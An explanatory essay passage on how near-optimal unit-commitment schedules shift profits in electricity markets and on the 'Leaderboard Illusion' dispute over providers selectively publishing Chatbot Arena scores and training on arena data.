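| 1st | $130,141 | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17th | $13,987 | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20th | $6,768 | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 34th | $111 | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The 34th schedule was within about a thousandth of a percent of the optimum, yet on average it shifted profits more than six times as much as the 17th did. In a simpler model, a schedule that cost 0.005 percent too much raised the electricity price for one hour from $60 to $115. A small error in the total therefore does not guarantee a comparably small error in one participant's profit.

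These studies measured how sensitive profits are to the choice of schedule, but they didn't test whether owners can exploit that sensitivity. To do so, an owner would have to predict how a false offer would change the schedule. This is much harder than inc-dec gaming, where the owner only needs to know which line is congested.

Operators can reduce the differences with make-whole payments, which compensate a plant whose revenue doesn't cover the costs stated in its offer. In the simpler model, these payments left almost no difference between near-optimal schedules. They work less well in the more realistic model, where the differences shown in the table remain even after the payments.

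Such side payments can also create new incentives to distort offers. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs) gives the example of JP Morgan's bidding in California, which led to a $410 million settlement. The settlement only roughly measures the damage, and the case concerned side payments, not inc-dec gaming or scheduling errors.

Eldridge and colleagues compare four ways of calculating prices. The standard method takes the chosen schedule as given, so two near-optimal schedules can lead to very different prices. If the operator instead calculates prices from a simplified problem in which plants can be partly switched on, the prices no longer depend on which schedule the software finds. They prove that this limits how much money in total a near-optimal schedule can shift among plants and consumers. The limit becomes tighter as the simplified problem gets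 closer to the real one.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 percent of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many unreleased versions at once and could list only the best one on the public leaderboard. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

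Picking the version with the highest score favors lucky versions as well as those voters prefer, and the effect of luck is called the optimizer's curse. To isolate it, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked in between. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap is within the margin of error, which was about 21 points for each score. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough for selection to raise the published score. With that margin, publishing the higher of two identical entries raises the score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 raises it by about 21. The Ladder wouldn't remove this gain, because it also publishes a participant's best score.

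The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage in practice. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These gains imply that the versions' scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena calls the spread in the simulation arbitrary and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce roughly that gain. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

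LMArena considers any larger gain legitimate because it would come from finding a better model. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that luck alone would seldom produce. A provider that can test both versions will release the one voters prefer, while a provider with a single entry has to guess which one that is. Singh and colleagues say only some providers knew they could run such tests. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can test as many versions as the site has room for.

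LMArena also argues that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in. If the old votes still count, this happens slowly. A score that is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 7 points too high after 6,000 votes and about 1.4 points too high after 30,000. Scoring the released model only on new votes would remove the bias at once.

In its reply, LMArena said that if more than 10 versions were in testing at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. It also said it would label retired models and state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three versions at a time. The blogger Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first response for not addressing what he saw as the main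 point, that providers could choose their best score and not disclose the others.

Providers can also train their models on what Chatbot Arena's users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. In an experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself. If models gain there in the same way, new votes won't correct the gain, because they come from similar users asking similar questions.
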